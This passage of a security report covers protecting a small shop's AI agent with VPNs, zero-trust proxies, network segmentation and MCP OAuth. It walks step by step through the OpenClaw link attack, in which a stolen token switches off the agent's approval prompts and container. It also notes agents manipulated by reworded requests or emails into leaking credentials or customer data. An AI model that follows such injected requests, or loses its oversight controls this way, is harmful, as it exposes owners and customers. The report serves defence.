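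MFA can also fail because the VPN doesn't enforce it. Help Net Security's *Exploited SonicWall SSL-VPN flaw lets attackers bypass SAML-enforced MFA (CVE-2026-19868)* (2026) describes a flaw in SonicWall firewalls that send users to an outside identity provider for MFA. An attacker with a password for another login method could skip the identity provider. Owners can look for this by checking that every login in the VPN's log has a matching MFA check in the identity provider's log.

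### Attacks on VPN appliances

A VPN is also exposed to the internet, so critics argue that it just gives attackers another target. Recent attacks on VPN appliances, the dedicated devices that many companies buy, support their argument.

| Product | Attacks began | What the attackers needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanti Connect Secure | March 2025 | No account |
| SonicWall firewalls | July 2025 | Stolen credentials |
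| Check Point remote access | May 2026 | No valid password |
| SonicWall SMA 1000 | June 2026 | No account |
| Ivanti Connect Secure | October 2026 | No account |
| SonicWall firewalls with outside MFA | By November 2026 | A valid password |

Four of the six attacks began without a valid password, and MFA can't stop an attacker who bypasses the login. Field Effect reports that Ivanti initially mistook the flaw behind the March 2025 attacks for a harmless bug. The German article *VPN-Exploit-Kampagne* blames the 2026 attacks mostly on owners who were slow to install updates and adds that the Check Point flaw affects only an outdated connection method.

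Updating promptly isn't always enough. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) describes how attackers combined several unknown flaws to take complete control of a fully updated Ivanti appliance in October. *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they copied stored credentials, collected administrator passwords for other machines and edited the logs. Ivanti had fixed part of the problem in one version in July but was still preparing the fix for others. Ivanti's tool for detecting tampering found nothing because the attackers changed the program only in memory and restored the stored settings afterwards.

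The June attack on SonicWall's SMA 1000 also shows the danger of relying on the loopback address. Help Net Security's *SonicWall SMA zero-days were exploited weeks before disclosure* (2026) explains that every copy of the appliance contained a database with the same default password. The database listened only locally, which would normally have protected it, but a flaw elsewhere in the appliance let attackers pass requests to it from the internet. From there they gained full control.

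These cases are a good reason to avoid appliances that the shop doesn't need, but a weaker reason to avoid VPNs in general. Several of the flaws were in web pages that a stranger could open, such as a login page. WireGuard has no web page and doesn't respond to anyone without an authorized key, so there is much less to attack. Its small codebase is also easier to check, though it could still contain a serious flaw.

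A VPN also protects the owner when the login behind it fails. If METR's server had accepted connections only through a VPN, the bug that turned off its Google login would have exposed the agents only to METR's own staff.

### Limiting what a VPN user can reach

Many VPNs put a connected device on the internal network and let it contact every machine there. In dozens of the Akira intrusions, the attackers went from logging in to encrypting files in under four hours, and in some cases in 55 minutes. A company that restricts access only after noticing an intruder would often be too late.

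WireGuard doesn't itself limit which programs on the shop's server a laptop may contact. The server's `AllowedIPs` setting controls which address each laptop may send from, and because WireGuard ties each address to a key, an ordinary firewall can use the address to identify the device. The shop can allow 10.8.0.2 and 10.8.0.3 to reach the login proxy, allow 10.8.0.4 to reach the backup port, and block everything else.

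An intruder with the manager's laptop would then reach the control panel's login page but not the database or the tool server. Anyone who gets past that login can still use the panel to command the agent, so the shop also needs to check what each user may do.

### The link that reached a local agent

CVE-2026-25253, the OpenClaw flaw mentioned earlier, let an attacker use a malicious link to take control of an agent that listened only locally. OpenClaw's control panel runs in the owner's browser and connects to the agent program, called the gateway. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how three ordinary features combined to cause the flaw. The panel accepted a new gateway address from a link, connected to it as soon as the page loaded, and sent the owner's token to log in. A link containing the attacker's address therefore sent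 the attacker the token.

If the agent was on the public internet, the attacker could log in with the token directly. For an agent on the loopback address, the attack continued through the owner's browser:

1. The owner visits the attacker's page, which opens the panel with the malicious link and receives the token.
2. The page tells the owner's browser to connect to the agent on the same computer. Browsers restrict most requests from one site to another, but for this type of connection, a WebSocket, the receiving program has to check which site is asking. OpenClaw didn't check.
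3. The attacker's page logs in with the stolen token.
4. It turns off the setting that asks the owner to approve dangerous commands, and moves command execution out of the container and onto the computer itself.
5. It runs any command the attacker wants.

All of this took a fraction of a second. The approval prompts and the container couldn't prevent it, because OpenClaw had designed them to restrain the agent, and anyone with the owner's token could switch both off.

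The flaw affected versions before 2026.1.29, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). OpenClaw now asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. Owners who ran an earlier version should also replace the token. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites an Oasis Security report of a similar flaw, through which a malicious page could hijack a locally run agent.

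A VPN would have blocked an attacker who tried to use the token from elsewhere, but not one who worked through the manager's browser, because the laptop is already inside the tunnel. That attacker would have needed to find the panel's private address, which is harder than guessing the standard loopback address and port but isn't a reliable defense. If the manager had already logged in, a passkey wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the browser might have attached the existing session to the attacker's request. The shop can reduce this risk by updating OpenClaw promptly and using a separate browser profile only for the control panel.

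## Checking every request with a zero-trust architecture

In a zero-trust architecture, the organization checks the identity and permissions behind each request, whatever network it comes from. A VPN, by contrast, checks a device when it connects, and programs behind the VPN often accept whatever that device sends next. Under zero trust, the shop controls which people and programs can use the agent, and which other systems the agent can contact.

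### From trusted networks to checked requests

Google built the best-known early zero-trust architecture, called BeyondCorp. According to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, the work began after a sophisticated attack in 2009. The first paper on the system, *BeyondCorp* (2014), explains that when a company relies on a firewall, an attacker who gets past it can reach the internal network fairly easily. Google decided to stop treating its own internal network as privileged and to move its internal applications onto the internet.

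Unlike the many agents exposed by mistake, Google's applications had a checkpoint in front of them. *BeyondCorp* (2016) describes an inventory that continuously tracks the state of known devices, and gateways that can turn away a device below a minimum level of trust. A central proxy enforces the company-wide rules, so developers don't have to build them into every application.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, set out a general model in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), its Special Publication 800-207. It lists seven tenets, of which these four matter most to the shop:

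- A network location doesn't earn trust. A request from the office has to pass the same checks as one from a café.
- Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs. Logging in to the control panel doesn't also open the database.
- The decision depends on current facts, such as the state of the device and the user's recent behavior.
- Checks take place before access begins and continue while it lasts.

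NIST leaves some room on how often to check. Its definition refers to decisions for each request, but the second tenet above grants access for a session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". An intruder who copies a session token could keep using it until the next full check, so longer sessions carry more risk.

NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. It calls this area an implicit trust zone and recommends making it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource. Chainstack's MCP server was in such a zone, so an attacker who had broken into a monitoring dashboard could use the server without logging in.

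### The components that make the decision

NIST divides the work among three components, which can all be part of one product.

| Component | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement point | The caller's request | Access to the resource, or a refusal |
| Policy engine | Details of the request, and what the organization knows about the caller, device, resource and current threats | A decision to grant, deny or revoke access |
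| Policy administrator | The policy engine's decision | An instruction to open or close the connection, and any token the session needs |

In the shop, the login proxy is the enforcement point. It requests a decision from the policy engine and acts on the policy administrator's instruction. These components should communicate over a channel that ordinary programs can't reach. Otherwise, an intruder on the agent's server might be able to send the proxy a false instruction to let them in.

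The policy engine can require a caller to meet every condition on a list, or it can add up points and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose the shop gave 50 points for a correct password, 30 for a known device and 20 for a usual location, and required 70. A thief with the manager's password could connect through a hacked computer in the same town and get in with 70 points, even though the device was unknown. If the shop required a known device regardless of score, the thief would fail.

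NIST favors scores that take recent behavior into account, because they adapt faster than rules someone has to edit. Such scores may suit a large company with thousands of users. For a control panel with two users, fixed conditions are safer and much easier to test.

### An employee opens the control panel

An identity-aware proxy is a reverse proxy that checks who is making a request, and often from which device, before passing it on. The shop's login proxy already requires a passkey. The shop now adds checks on the device and the user's role. Written out in general terms, the rule is:

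```
resource:  control panel
allow if   user role       = agent operator
and        login           = passkey, within the last 8 hours
and        device          = has a valid certificate from the shop
and        device updates  = installed within the last 14 days
otherwise  refuse
```

When the operations manager opens the panel, the request goes through these steps:

1. The browser connects to the proxy. The laptop presents a certificate that the shop installed on it, and proves that it has the matching private key.
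2. The proxy finds no current session, so it sends the browser to the identity provider, where the manager logs in with a passkey.
3. The identity provider returns a signed statement with the manager's name, role and time of login.
4. The proxy sends these details to the policy engine. The engine looks up the laptop in the shop's device list, finds that the request meets every condition, and logs its decision.
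5. The policy administrator creates an eight-hour session and tells the proxy to accept it.
6. The proxy passes the request to the panel at 127.0.0.1, port 18789.

The proxy repeats the check for later requests. If the laptop passes its 14-day update limit at noon, the next page the manager requests won't load, even if the session has hours left.

The shop's bookkeeper also has a passkey and a company laptop but isn't an agent operator, so the policy engine refuses the bookkeeper's request at step 4.

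The proxy can't control everything that happens inside the panel. The panel uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries many messages. A typical proxy checks the request that opens the connection, then passes the messages through without examining them. So the proxy can keep the bookkeeper out, but it can't easily let the support lead read conversations without also letting them change the settings. That would require separate permissions in the panel, which OpenClaw's shared token doesn't provide.

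An open WebSocket can also outlast the session that allowed it. The shop should check that the proxy closes the connection when the session ends or the owner removes the user. To test this, the owner can open the panel with a spare account, disable the account, and see whether the panel still responds.

### Another program calls the agent

A program can't tap a security key, so developers often give it an API key, a fixed secret that it sends with each request. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has a copy can use it. Developers also tend to leave these keys in configuration files and logs.

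A certificate with a private key is safer, because a program can prove it has the key without sending it. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the caller presents one too. The caller's certificate can name a particular program, which gives that program a workload identity.

SPIFFE is a standard for naming programs and issuing them such credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists both as a possible way to identify agents.

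Suppose the shop's order system runs on another server and sends the agent a message when a parcel ships, so that the agent can email the customer.

1. The order program starts and requests an identity from a service on its own server. The service checks facts about the program, such as which user account it runs under and where its file is.
2. If the facts match an entry that an administrator created earlier, the service gives the program a private key and a certificate. The certificate names the program `spiffe://shop.example/orders` and lasts one hour.
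3. The order program connects to the proxy in front of the agent. The proxy presents its own certificate, so the program can confirm that it has reached the right server.
4. The order program presents its certificate and uses its private key to sign data from this particular connection. A recording of the exchange is therefore useless for opening another connection.
5. The proxy checks the signature, the issuer and the expiry time, then looks up what the order program may do. The rule allows it to report shipped parcels and nothing else.
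6. The proxy passes the report to the agent program.

If the certificate has expired, the proxy refuses the connection at step 5 and never passes a report to the agent.

The order program gets a new certificate every 30 minutes, so in normal use it always has a valid one. If a thief copied the certificate and private key at a random moment, the copy would work for another 30 to 60 minutes, 45 on average. The key that an attacker stole from METR worked for three weeks. A short lifetime helps much less if the thief still controls the order server, because they can copy each new certificate as it arrives.

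Short-lived certificates also need accurate clocks. If the proxy's clock ran two hours slow, it would reject every new certificate as not yet valid and accept some that had already expired. The right fix is to correct the clock, but somebody in a hurry might turn off the expiry check instead.

### The same failures with a VPN

The table shows how each design handles a stolen password, an unknown device and an expired certificate. It lists WireGuard separately from a password-based VPN because VPN products vary.

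| Failure | VPN with only a password | WireGuard | Identity-aware proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has the manager's password | Lets the thief in | Refuses, because the thief has no key | Refuses, because the thief has no passkey or device certificate |
| Someone with a correct login uses an unknown device | Lets the device in | Refuses without replying | Refuses, because the device has no certificate |
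| A program's certificate has expired | Doesn't check certificates | Has keys with no expiry date | Refuses the connection |

WireGuard handles the first two failures as well as the proxy does, but the proxy also checks which person is using the laptop, whether the laptop has its updates, and what that person's role allows. If the shop forgets to remove an old backup server from WireGuard's list, the server's key will keep working indefinitely, whereas a certificate would expire on its own.

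WireGuard is harder for strangers to find than a proxy. They can find a proxy on the public internet and look for flaws in its software or flood it with traffic, a weakness that NIST notes in this kind of design.

The shop should use both a VPN and a proxy for its control panel. The shop has only two operators, so managing their VPN access takes little work. The VPN hides the proxy from strangers, and the proxy checks the people and devices that the VPN admits. Combining the VPN with a certificate suits the order system, because the VPN identifies the server and the certificate identifies the program running on it.

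A proxy without a VPN is reasonable if many people need access, or if contractors can't install a VPN on their computers. Somebody then has to install the proxy's security updates quickly.

NIST says remote staff shouldn't have to go through the company's own network to reach a cloud service. This advice doesn't apply to the shop's VPN, which ends at the agent's own server instead of sending traffic through the office first.

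### Letting the agent reach only its database and mail service

Network segmentation limits what an intruder who has broken into one program can reach next. The owner divides the network into small parts and blocks all connections between them except those on an allowed list. NIST describes doing this either with a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources, or with a firewall on each machine.

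Counting the login proxy, the database and the email provider, the shop's agent has seven parts. Each could try to connect to the other six, which makes 42 possible connections. The agent needs only these six:

- login proxy to control panel
- control panel to agent program
- agent program to model server
- agent program to tool server
- tool server to database
- tool server to email provider

The order system needs one more connection, to the proxy. The shop can block all other connections except those administrators need for maintenance.

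The cloud provider's firewall can't separate programs on the same server, because traffic between them never leaves it. Linux's own firewall can filter outgoing traffic by the user account that a program runs under. If the tool server has an account called `toolserver`, the rules could look like this:

```
table inet agent_limits {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
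    meta skuid "toolserver" ct state established accept
    meta skuid "toolserver" ip daddr 10.20.0.5 tcp dport 5432 accept
    meta skuid "toolserver" ip daddr 192.0.2.25 tcp dport { 587, 993 } accept
    meta skuid "toolserver" drop
  }
}
```

The first `toolserver` rule lets the tool server answer the agent program's calls. The next two allow new connections to the database and the email provider, whose addresses here are examples. The last drops everything else the account sends over IPv4 or IPv6.

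These rules also block DNS, the system that finds the address for a hostname. The tool server would need the email provider's address in a local file, so it could no longer connect if the provider changed that address. Allowing DNS lookups to any destination would fix this, but an intruder could then hide stolen data in the lookups. A better solution is to send mail traffic through a small outgoing proxy that looks up addresses itself and allows only the email provider's hostname.

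The shop can test the rules by trying to open an unrelated website from the `toolserver` account, which should fail, and then running a database query, which should work. It should repeat both tests after a restart, in case the rules don't load automatically.

The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend similar limits. The practices they published on 16 October 2026 include least-privilege access and "strict network allowlists routed through a monitored gateway", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but the practices can also apply to a business that runs one.

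Segmentation would probably have kept Chainstack's attacker from reaching the MCP server through the dashboard, unless the dashboard legitimately needed to connect to that server. But segmentation can't stop stolen data from leaving in an ordinary reply, which the first rule above allows.

### Evidence on cost and effect

No study appears to have compared break-in rates with and without a zero-trust architecture, as Microsoft's study did for MFA. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations and companies describing their own systems.

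*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest demonstration. NIST worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 example systems in a laboratory and ran each through a set of access scenarios. The results are good evidence of which products work together and which access requests they can block. They don't show how often real attackers would get through, and the participating companies had an interest in showing what their products could do.

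The builds also show how much work the full design can take. Each used products from three to ten companies, not counting the certificate supplier. A small organization would need fewer, since the builds included testing tools and NIST wanted to show a product from every vendor. Many of the products in the early builds didn't work together without custom changes. Two of these early builds checked the user and the user's device but not the machine hosting the resource, so they would not have detected tampering with the server.

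Later builds had other gaps. In one, Forescout's software could receive reports of failed device checks from Microsoft's software but could not pass on problems it found itself. Borchert and colleagues also found that when a system has several decision points, they typically don't share information. One might have data showing that a laptop is missing updates while another has data showing that its user is behaving suspiciously, so neither has all the relevant information. The rules are also spread across products, which makes it hard to tell what the organization as a whole allows.

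Borchert and colleagues argue that organizations of any size can use zero trust, because it is a set of principles they can apply gradually. That seems right for the shop, which has only a few connections to control and can keep all its rules in one place. A large company needs a complete list of its applications and user roles before it can write useful rules, and it may not have one.

Google's experience is a case study from one company with unusual resources. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* reports that new employees get started more easily without a VPN and that replacement laptops are quick to activate. These benefits for staff don't show that Google had fewer break-ins. Google issues and manages the laptops and also sells zero-trust products, so other organizations shouldn't assume they would get the same results.

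### Government work on agent identity

NIST is still working out how to apply identity standards to agents. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts will lead to voluntary guidelines. (NIST's recent pages call AI "super intelligence" or "SI" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, as NIST's *Super intelligence* explains.)

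In a concept paper published the same month, Booth and colleagues ask how zero-trust principles should apply to an agent's permissions, and how to grant the fewest necessary privileges when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. A program that always runs the same three queries needs permission for only those three, but an agent may combine its tools in ways its owner didn't expect.

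The paper concentrates on agents inside organizations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. This gap matters to the shop because a customer might soon send their own agent to ask about a refund. The shop could check the customer's login but would have little control over the agent using it.

NIST advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, instead of lending it an employee's account. Suppose the shop's agent logged in to the mailbox as the operations manager. The mail provider's log would show the manager sending every message, so nobody could use it to tell whether a person or the agent had sent a fraudulent refund email. If the agent had a separate account, the log would show which of them sent the email, and the shop could block the agent without locking out the manager.

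On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for records that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. This separation is important because rewording a request can change what an agent does. In Wiz's test, rewording was enough to get credentials from an agent. A proxy or firewall rule gives the same result however the request is worded.

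These tenets are a starting point for NIST's project, not a finished standard, and NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet all of them. The NCCoE, the NIST center that runs the project, says on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* that it will publish resources and take comments on a rolling basis. The shop doesn't need to wait, because separate accounts, short-lived certificates and narrow permissions are available now.

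### How a zero-trust design can fail

Critics object that the proxy and identity provider become the most valuable targets. An intruder who controls the identity provider can create a user with the operator role, and one who controls the policy engine can change the rules. NIST adds that even reading the rules would help an attacker, because they show which accounts are worth stealing. It recommends letting only dedicated administrator accounts access these systems and logging every change. An alert whenever someone gains the operator role would be simple and useful for the shop, since that should happen only a few times a year.

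These systems can also fail without an attack. Suppose the proxy, identity provider and policy engine each work 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. All three would be working 0.999³, or 99.7%, of the time. The control panel would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if it depended on only one of them. The shop should keep an emergency way in, such as an SSH login with a hardware key, and set an alert for its use, because it bypasses every other check.

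Routes that bypass the proxy are probably a more common problem for small organizations. The proxy protects the control panel only if every request goes through it. A published container port, a forgotten tunnel or a second hostname could lead straight to the panel. The proxy's rules can also miss an address, as nginx-ui's login check did. After every change, the shop should therefore try to reach the panel and tool server directly, both from the internet and from another machine on its private network.

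The shop can check the identity of everyone who opens the control panel, but it can't stop customers' emails to the support mailbox from reaching the model without those checks. NIST says its zero-trust tenets don't apply to anonymous public services, because an organization can't impose its own rules on strangers.

An approved request can also do harm. If someone uses an email to persuade the agent to look up another customer's address, the request still passes every identity check. NIST described a similar risk in 2020, warning that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task the attacker has no right to perform.

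Checking recent behavior can catch some of this. In NIST's example, a personnel employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and an alert might follow if the number suddenly exceeds 100. The shop's agent normally makes 200 lookups a day, so the shop might set its alert at 400. An intruder who stayed just under that limit could make about 200 extra lookups a day and would need 250 days to copy all 50,000 records one at a time. But if each lookup returned a page of 100 customers, the intruder would need only 500 lookups and could finish in two and a half days. The alert should therefore count the records the tool server returns, not the requests.

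## Authentication between agents and their tool servers

The shop's firewall and proxy limit who can reach the tool server, but it still accepts every call that gets through. To check callers itself, it needs a static key or OAuth.

### No login, a static key or OAuth

A static key is a fixed secret, like the API keys described earlier. With OAuth, the caller instead sends a temporary access token issued by an authorization server, which handles the login. Of the tool servers in Zhou and colleagues' data, 29% use a static key, 30% use OAuth, and the rest have no login.

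| Option | Defensible when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No login | The tools only read public information, and the server stores no credentials for anything private | Anyone can call any tool |
| Static key | A few programs call the server, and one owner controls them all | A stolen key works until the owner replaces it |
| OAuth | Several people connect, or the owner doesn't control their software | Developers can get any of its many steps wrong |

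A server that only gives out a shop's opening hours doesn't need a login. If a more sensitive server has to be public, Wiz recommends requiring a login for tool calls, even if strangers can see the list of tools.

A static key is enough for the shop at the moment, because only its own agent program calls the tool server. The key should be long and random. Padilla found that the fixed tokens described in the study's security advisories were often predictable or empty. A caller can get in with an empty token if the owner never sets a key and the server only checks whether the caller's value matches its own.

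Now suppose the support lead and the operations manager want to look up customers through AI assistants on their laptops. If they share a key, the tool server can't tell them apart, and the shop has to replace the key everywhere when one of them leaves. Separate keys would fix this, but each would probably sit in a settings file on a laptop, and attackers look for such files. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports that scanners requested these files from an ordinary web server, in case a developer had uploaded one by mistake. OAuth becomes worth the effort here, because each person can log in and approve their own assistant.

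### How an assistant gets a token

Suppose the shop's tool server is now at `https://tools.shop.example/mcp`, and the support lead connects an assistant to it. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), this happens:

1. The assistant calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses with error 401 and gives the address of a document about itself. This blocks anonymous callers.
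2. In the discovery step, the assistant reads that document to find the authorization server, then fetches the authorization server's own description. It uses HTTPS, so an attacker on the network can't substitute a false login server. The assistant also records the authorization server's identifier, called the issuer.
3. In client registration, the authorization server learns the assistant's name and redirect address, which is where the browser will deliver the result of the login. It will later accept only that exact address, so an attacker can't swap in another.
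4. The assistant creates a random secret, called the verifier, and calculates a hash of it, called the challenge. It then opens the login page in the support lead's browser. The request includes the challenge, the redirect address, the tool server's address, the permissions it wants and a random value called `state`.
5. The support lead logs in and sees a consent page, which should show the program's name, the permissions and the redirect address. This is the support lead's chance to refuse a malicious program.
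6. The browser takes a single-use authorization code to the assistant, along with the `state` value and normally the issuer. Checking `state` stops an attacker from inserting the result of a different login. Checking the issuer stops a malicious authorization server from tricking the assistant into handing over a code from an honest one.
7. The assistant sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who intercepted the code doesn't have the verifier, so they can't use it.
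8. The authorization server issues an access token for this tool server only. The assistant sends it with every request, and the tool server checks its expiry date, its permissions and which server it is for. This blocks tokens meant for other services.

Steps 4 and 7 make up PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, so an attacker who sees the challenge can't work out the verifier. An older method called `plain` uses the verifier itself as the challenge, which exposes it to anyone who can read the login request.

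PKCE proves that the program redeeming the authorization code also started the login, but not that the program is legitimate. An attacker can start a login with their own verifier and persuade a user to approve it. Only the redirect address check and the consent page can stop that attack. PKCE doesn't protect the access token either, so the Model Context Protocol specification recommends tokens that expire quickly.

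Client registration can work in three ways. An administrator can enter each program by hand, which is the safest choice for an organization with two users. A program can instead publish a metadata document at a web address and use that address as its ID. An attacker can't change the redirect addresses in another company's document, but can publish a document of their own. The authorization server should refuse to fetch documents from private addresses, because an attacker could use the fetch to reach internal systems. Finally, dynamic client registration lets any program submit its own details and receive an ID immediately.

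### What the specification requires

MCP names its versions by date, and its rules on authorization have changed in every version since the first.

| Version | Authorization rules |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None |
| 26 March 2025 | Added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Added the discovery document and tokens bound to one server |
| 25 November 2025 | Preferred metadata documents and kept dynamic registration as a fallback |
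| 28 July 2026 | Deprecated dynamic registration, and required clients to check the issuer whenever the response includes it |

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the authorization framework as new in March 2025. Under the July 2026 version, a client may not reuse its credentials with a different authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to *Authorization* (2025) from the March version, and it remains optional in the November 2025 and July 2026 versions. Servers that use HTTP and have authorization "should" follow the OAuth rules, which in a technical standard means that developers can depart from them for a good reason. The "must" rules, such as checking which server a token is for, apply to servers that follow the OAuth framework. A server with no login or with a static key can therefore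 comply with MCP.

The March 2025 OAuth requirement in Model Context Protocol (2025) covers only "MCP auth implementations", meaning software whose developers have chosen to include authorization. A server with customer records still needs a login, but its owner can't rely on the protocol to provide one. Some researchers describe the rules as stricter. Sohail writes that the June 2025 version mandates OAuth for all hosted remote servers, and Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from March 2025.

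The July 2026 version also puts the tool's name in a request header, so that a proxy can allow or block individual tools without reading the whole message. The shop could use this to let the support lead's assistant look up customers but not send email. The tool server must reject any request whose header and body name different tools, because otherwise a caller could label a forbidden call as a permitted one.

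### Which version exposed servers use

Nearly all the exposed servers Wiz examined reported the November 2024 version, while 89.4% of those in the Censys census reported the March 2025 version. The scanners may have requested different versions.

Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) requires a server to repeat the requested version if it supports it. Otherwise, the server replies with another version, preferably its latest. A server that supports every version up to November 2025 would therefore answer like this:

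| Version the scanner requests | Version the server reports |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | November 2024 |
| March 2025 | March 2025 |
| One that doesn't exist | Normally November 2025 |

Wiz and Censys could have scanned the same server and recorded different protocol versions, because some servers accept more than one. For example, pmcp, a library for building these servers, supports the November 2025 version but still accepts the November 2024 version for older clients.

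Neither company reports which protocol version its scanner requested, but the Censys results fit a request for March 2025. Servers that support that version would repeat it, and only the others would report a different one. In the census, 8.3% of servers reported November 2024 and 1.7% reported June or November 2025. In April 2026, Censys also described March 2025 as the current version, although two newer ones were out, so its developers probably built the scanner to request it. The scanner handshake that Santander Pelaez published also requests March 2025.

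The evidence about Wiz's scanner is weaker. The sample handshake in MCP's March 2025 documentation requests the November 2024 version. If Wiz's developers copied that sample, most servers would have returned the same version in their replies.

Differences between the samples are a much less likely explanation. Only 1,034 of the 12,520 services in the Censys census (8.3%) reported the November 2024 version. If Wiz had picked ten of the 12,520 at random, the chance that all ten reported that version would be about 1 in 70 billion. Wiz's sample wasn't random, because it came from companies' cloud environments. But many of the Censys services are also in the cloud, so this could hardly explain why nearly all of Wiz's sample reported that version.

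Version negotiation is therefore the best explanation, though it isn't proven. A researcher could test it by requesting several versions from the same servers. For servers that support the July 2026 version, the optional discovery request is simpler, because it returns all supported versions.

A server's reported version is also a poor indicator of whether it requires a login. Every service in the Censys census answered without a login, even though most reported a version that includes authorization rules. An owner can also protect a server that uses the 2024 version, which lacks those rules, with a static key. Wiz's data doesn't establish its claim that the old version is partly to blame for missing logins.

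### How researchers chose 119 OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 tool servers that use OAuth. They kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, because registering a test program by hand on each server would have taken too long. They then removed 999:

| Reason for removal | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of another deployment | 387 |
| Strict company access controls | 316 |
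| Connection or other failure | 207 |
| Dynamic registration didn't work | 50 |
| No login after all | 32 |
| Login finished without any action by the user | 7 |

The researchers logged in to the remaining 119 servers with their own accounts, recorded the traffic and changed parts of the requests to see whether the servers would reject them. Software flagged possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand. They report 325 flaws, with at least one in each server, although their counts by type add up to 335.

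The study found registration flaws in 115 of the servers it tested (96.6%). That percentage doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general, because the researchers chose only servers with dynamic registration, and 54% of the original 2,428 didn't advertise it. They also couldn't test companies with strict access controls, and those companies are probably more careful about security.

Excluding the duplicates and the servers that had no login leaves 699 deployments. The study shows that at least 17% of these have a flaw, but not whether the rest do. The results are more informative about servers that let anyone register a program and log in. If the 119 were a random sample of that group, we could be 95% confident that at least 97.5% of the group has a flaw.

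In this study, a flaw means a failed security check. The researchers didn't take over any real user's account, and many of the attacks need a victim to click a link. But the flaws were serious enough to receive nine CVE numbers, seven of them for unrestricted registration.

### The main flaws and their repairs

| Cause | Servers | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a program with any redirect address | 114 | An attacker can have a victim's code sent to their own site | Accept only known addresses, or register programs by hand |
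| The server doesn't insist on PKCE with a hashed challenge | 81 | Someone who intercepts a code may be able to use it | Reject requests with no challenge or with the `plain` method |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 | The user can't see where the code will go | Always show the address, with a warning if it is on the user's own computer |
| The server doesn't check the redirect address strictly | 28 | An attacker can change the address in a real program's login link | Require an exact match |
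| The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | A malicious program can pose as a familiar one | Reject unknown IDs |
| The tool server uses PKCE with its callers but not with an outside service | 12 | Codes from the outside service have less protection | Use PKCE for both logins |
| The tool server stores the final redirect address in a value that the browser can change | 7 | An attacker can edit it and receive the code | Keep the address on the server and send only a random reference to it |

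In addition, six servers accepted the same code twice, and three had a missing or predictable `state` value.

One of the affected servers gave AI coding tools access to a company's error reports. An attacker could register a program on it with their own redirect address and send a user the login link. The user would see the company's real login page and approve the request, and the browser would then send the authorization code to the attacker. Neither checking the page's web address nor using a passkey would help, because the user would be logging in to the right site.

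Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers require PKCE, which they say would eliminate the most common flaw, but unrestricted registration is more common by their own counts. PKCE also wouldn't have stopped the attack on the error-report server, because the attacker starts the login and so knows the verifier.

The same objection applies to another of the paper's cases, a document-editing server that accepted a changed redirect address and didn't require PKCE. The attacker writes the login link, so they could have included their own PKCE challenge. Both servers needed to restrict redirect addresses first. PKCE is still worth requiring because it protects logins that a legitimate program starts.

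### Why a tool server shouldn't forward a user's token

Of the 119 servers, 81 connect to an outside service on the user's behalf. Suppose the shop's tool server also lets the support lead search a personal mailbox. A developer might have the server pass the support lead's token on to the email provider. MCP's OAuth rules forbid this. A server "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens" than those meant for itself.

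A tool server can forward the assistant's token to an email provider only if the provider accepts tokens meant for the tool server. Anyone who stole the token could then use it to read the mailbox directly. The assistant could also bypass the tool server's limits and logs, and the provider might not be able to tell which program was making the requests.

Accepting tokens meant for other services is just as risky. If the tool server accepted any token issued by the shop's identity provider, a newsletter program that the support lead had approved could use its own token to look up customers.

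A correct tool server uses two tokens:

1. The assistant sends token A, which is valid only at the tool server.
2. The tool server checks token A and identifies the support lead.
3. It finds token B, which the email provider issued to the tool server when the support lead approved the connection.
4. It searches the mailbox with token B and returns only the results.

The provider never receives token A, and the assistant never receives token B. The tool server also has to store token B under the right user. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that tool servers commonly reuse a stored authorization without checking who is calling. At the shop, that mistake could let the operations manager read the support lead's email.

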